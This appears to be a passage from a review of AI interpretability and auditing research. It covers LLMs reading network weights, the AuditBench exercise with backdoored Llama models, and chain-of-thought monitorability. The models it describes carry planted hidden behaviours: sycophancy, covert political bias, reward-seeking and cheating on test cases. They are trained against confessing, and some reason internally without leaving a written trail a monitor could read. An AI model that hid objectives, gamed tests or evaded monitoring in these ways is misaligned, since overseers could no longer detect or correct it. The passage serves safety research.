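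Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify what small networks did by reading their weights as text. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the main experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, adding untrained networks as controls. Opus 5.5 recognized all ten untrained networks. When it read the middle layers of small language models, its answers included the right copying head in all 15 runs. But in every run it also said that the training text was English, although two of the three models had learned from Python code and romanized Japanese.

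*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar weakness. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers but no tools. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Opus still found the four outputs that belonged together. But it then named the classes in their usual order, and was wrong about all nine pairs it interpreted. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal photos, and labeled the output for trees "frog". Most of these experiments were run only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader.

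These results suggest that a model reading the toy network's weights might find the fetching head more easily than it could say what zeel means. But there is at least one encouraging exception. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 pairs of fine-tuned language models in which one model was sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear), and Opus 5.5 identified that model from the weights in all six runs. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four attempts, but it succeeded on all three pairs when it could also see attention patterns.

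Training a model specifically for the job may work better. Ahmed describes earlier research on "weight oracles", language models fine-tuned to read weights with the help of ordinary code. These models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. He also describes a method that trains an add-on to explain in words how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. An auditor would want a similar explanation of a newly stored program.

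### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test whether such methods work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. The researchers know the right answer in advance, as they do with networks compiled by Tracr. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers intended. Three of the teams found this objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

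People can do an exercise like this only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run repeatedly. They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training made the models much less likely to admit to their behaviour.

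The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 16 runs for each model and tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write varied user messages | 53.2% |
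| Having the model continue varied openings of its own replies | 51.6% |
| Adding a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to generate many different prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation. Tools that do look inside helped on some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. When such models received the stricter training instead, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with none.

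One planted behaviour is a good match for zeel. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the five internal tools helped. Three of them used activations from 50 generic questions, which probably never triggered the behaviour. The investigator had more success when it had the model write user messages, the kind of input the model had seen in training. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and this clue led the investigator to the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

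Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 40,000 documents about the behaviour and the other half on conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. When the investigator had them continue raw text, it found the behaviour more than 80% of the time, perhaps because these models wrote more text like the documents. On models trained on conversations and then given the stricter training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a model learns a program from documents and stores it as a description, auditors may sometimes be able to make the model write that description out.

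Finding a clue did not always lead to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An internal tool detected features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Similarly, an auditor could find the entry for zeel and still not recognize it as a program.

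In these exercises, researchers planted behaviours in one model using fairly narrow training. We can't infer from the results how often the same tools would find something that developed during ordinary training.

### Where the program runs

An auditor may not need to trace a circuit if the model writes out the steps of a stored program. But if the toy network answers "zeel 3" with only "4", it has run the program internally, and the auditor can find it only by examining the network's internals.

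In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe written reasoning as an opportunity for safety, because people or other models can read it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but they warn that this opportunity may be fragile. Monitoring usually means having one model review another's actions and reasoning, as UK AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

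Models can now solve much harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the earlier models that UK AISI tested was about six minutes. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) described how the foundations of oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that tests of new models showed many of these foundations weakening, some faster than they had expected.

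These times measure how hard the problems are for people. A model might solve them with shortcuts that need few steps, so the times are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra contains an interpreter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate, somewhat more relevant test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people probably 15 to 40 minutes. It also reports large improvements on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of lookups. Running a program with variables requires the same ability, and Wu, Geiger and Millière found a mechanism for it in a much smaller transformer.

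In the earlier experiments, Llama models could run composite programs only if they wrote out the steps. An auditor of those models could reasonably expect a long stored program to show up in the text. The new results make that expectation much less safe for the strongest models. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of previous models. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring this reasoning "has no good substitute now". If so, auditors increasingly need methods for reading programs inside a model, but those methods are not ready yet.

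### Whether auditors should rely on circuits

Researchers disagreed about this well before the current models. In a public debate in September 2023, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that using interpretability to check a model for deception was not feasible, because deception might be spread so widely through the model that no single part is deceptive. He also pointed out that the circuit Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small was already large, even though it covered only the choice between two names and didn't explain all of the model's performance. Segerie preferred to monitor behaviour, and expected that if a company ever announced that it had caught a deceptive model, it would not have done so with interpretability alone.

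Lucius Bushnaq, who later proposed the conjecture about networks and program learners, agreed that interpretability was of almost no practical use at the time. He thought researchers were analysing networks in the wrong units. He compared this to trying to understand a laptop from a record of its transistors by asking whether a particular transistor belongs to the web browser. That question makes no sense, he said, because every program uses the same transistors, so one first has to find a translation from transistors to code. Bushnaq expected such a translation to exist for neural networks, because he thought a network that works well beyond its training data must have a description much shorter than its list of weights. He wanted to understand networks well enough to rule out that a given kind of training could produce a model whose deception his methods would miss. He doubted that studying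 behaviour from outside could ever provide that assurance.

His comparison fits an interpreter well. The toy network's doubling neurons are no more part of zeel than a transistor is part of the browser. But Bushnaq also suggested that stored data would be relatively easy to handle. When Segerie objected that a chess network might just memorize endgames, Bushnaq replied that one could set memorized material aside, like the contents of a hard disk, and concentrate on how the network determines when to use it. This is plausible for facts such as the name of an actor's mother. A hard disk also holds programs, though, and an auditor would have the most reason to examine those.

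The benchmark results mostly support Segerie's practical advice, since the best tools worked from outside the model. Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. By chatting with one version of the model, the investigator found a planted scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two external tools. The investigator also used prompts to follow up on what it found with internal tools. Combining the two approaches is more promising than using either alone, because clues from inside the model can help an auditor choose which rare prompts to try.

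It is harder to say whether circuits could ever support a guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Gao and colleagues accept that this conjecture could be false, and that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They suggest training a sparse counterpart of a model on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception or refusal, instead of explaining the whole model. The sparse counterpart could then be part of the case that the model is safe. For a model that contains an interpreter, this would be useful only if the chosen inputs included the ones that make it run the dangerous program.
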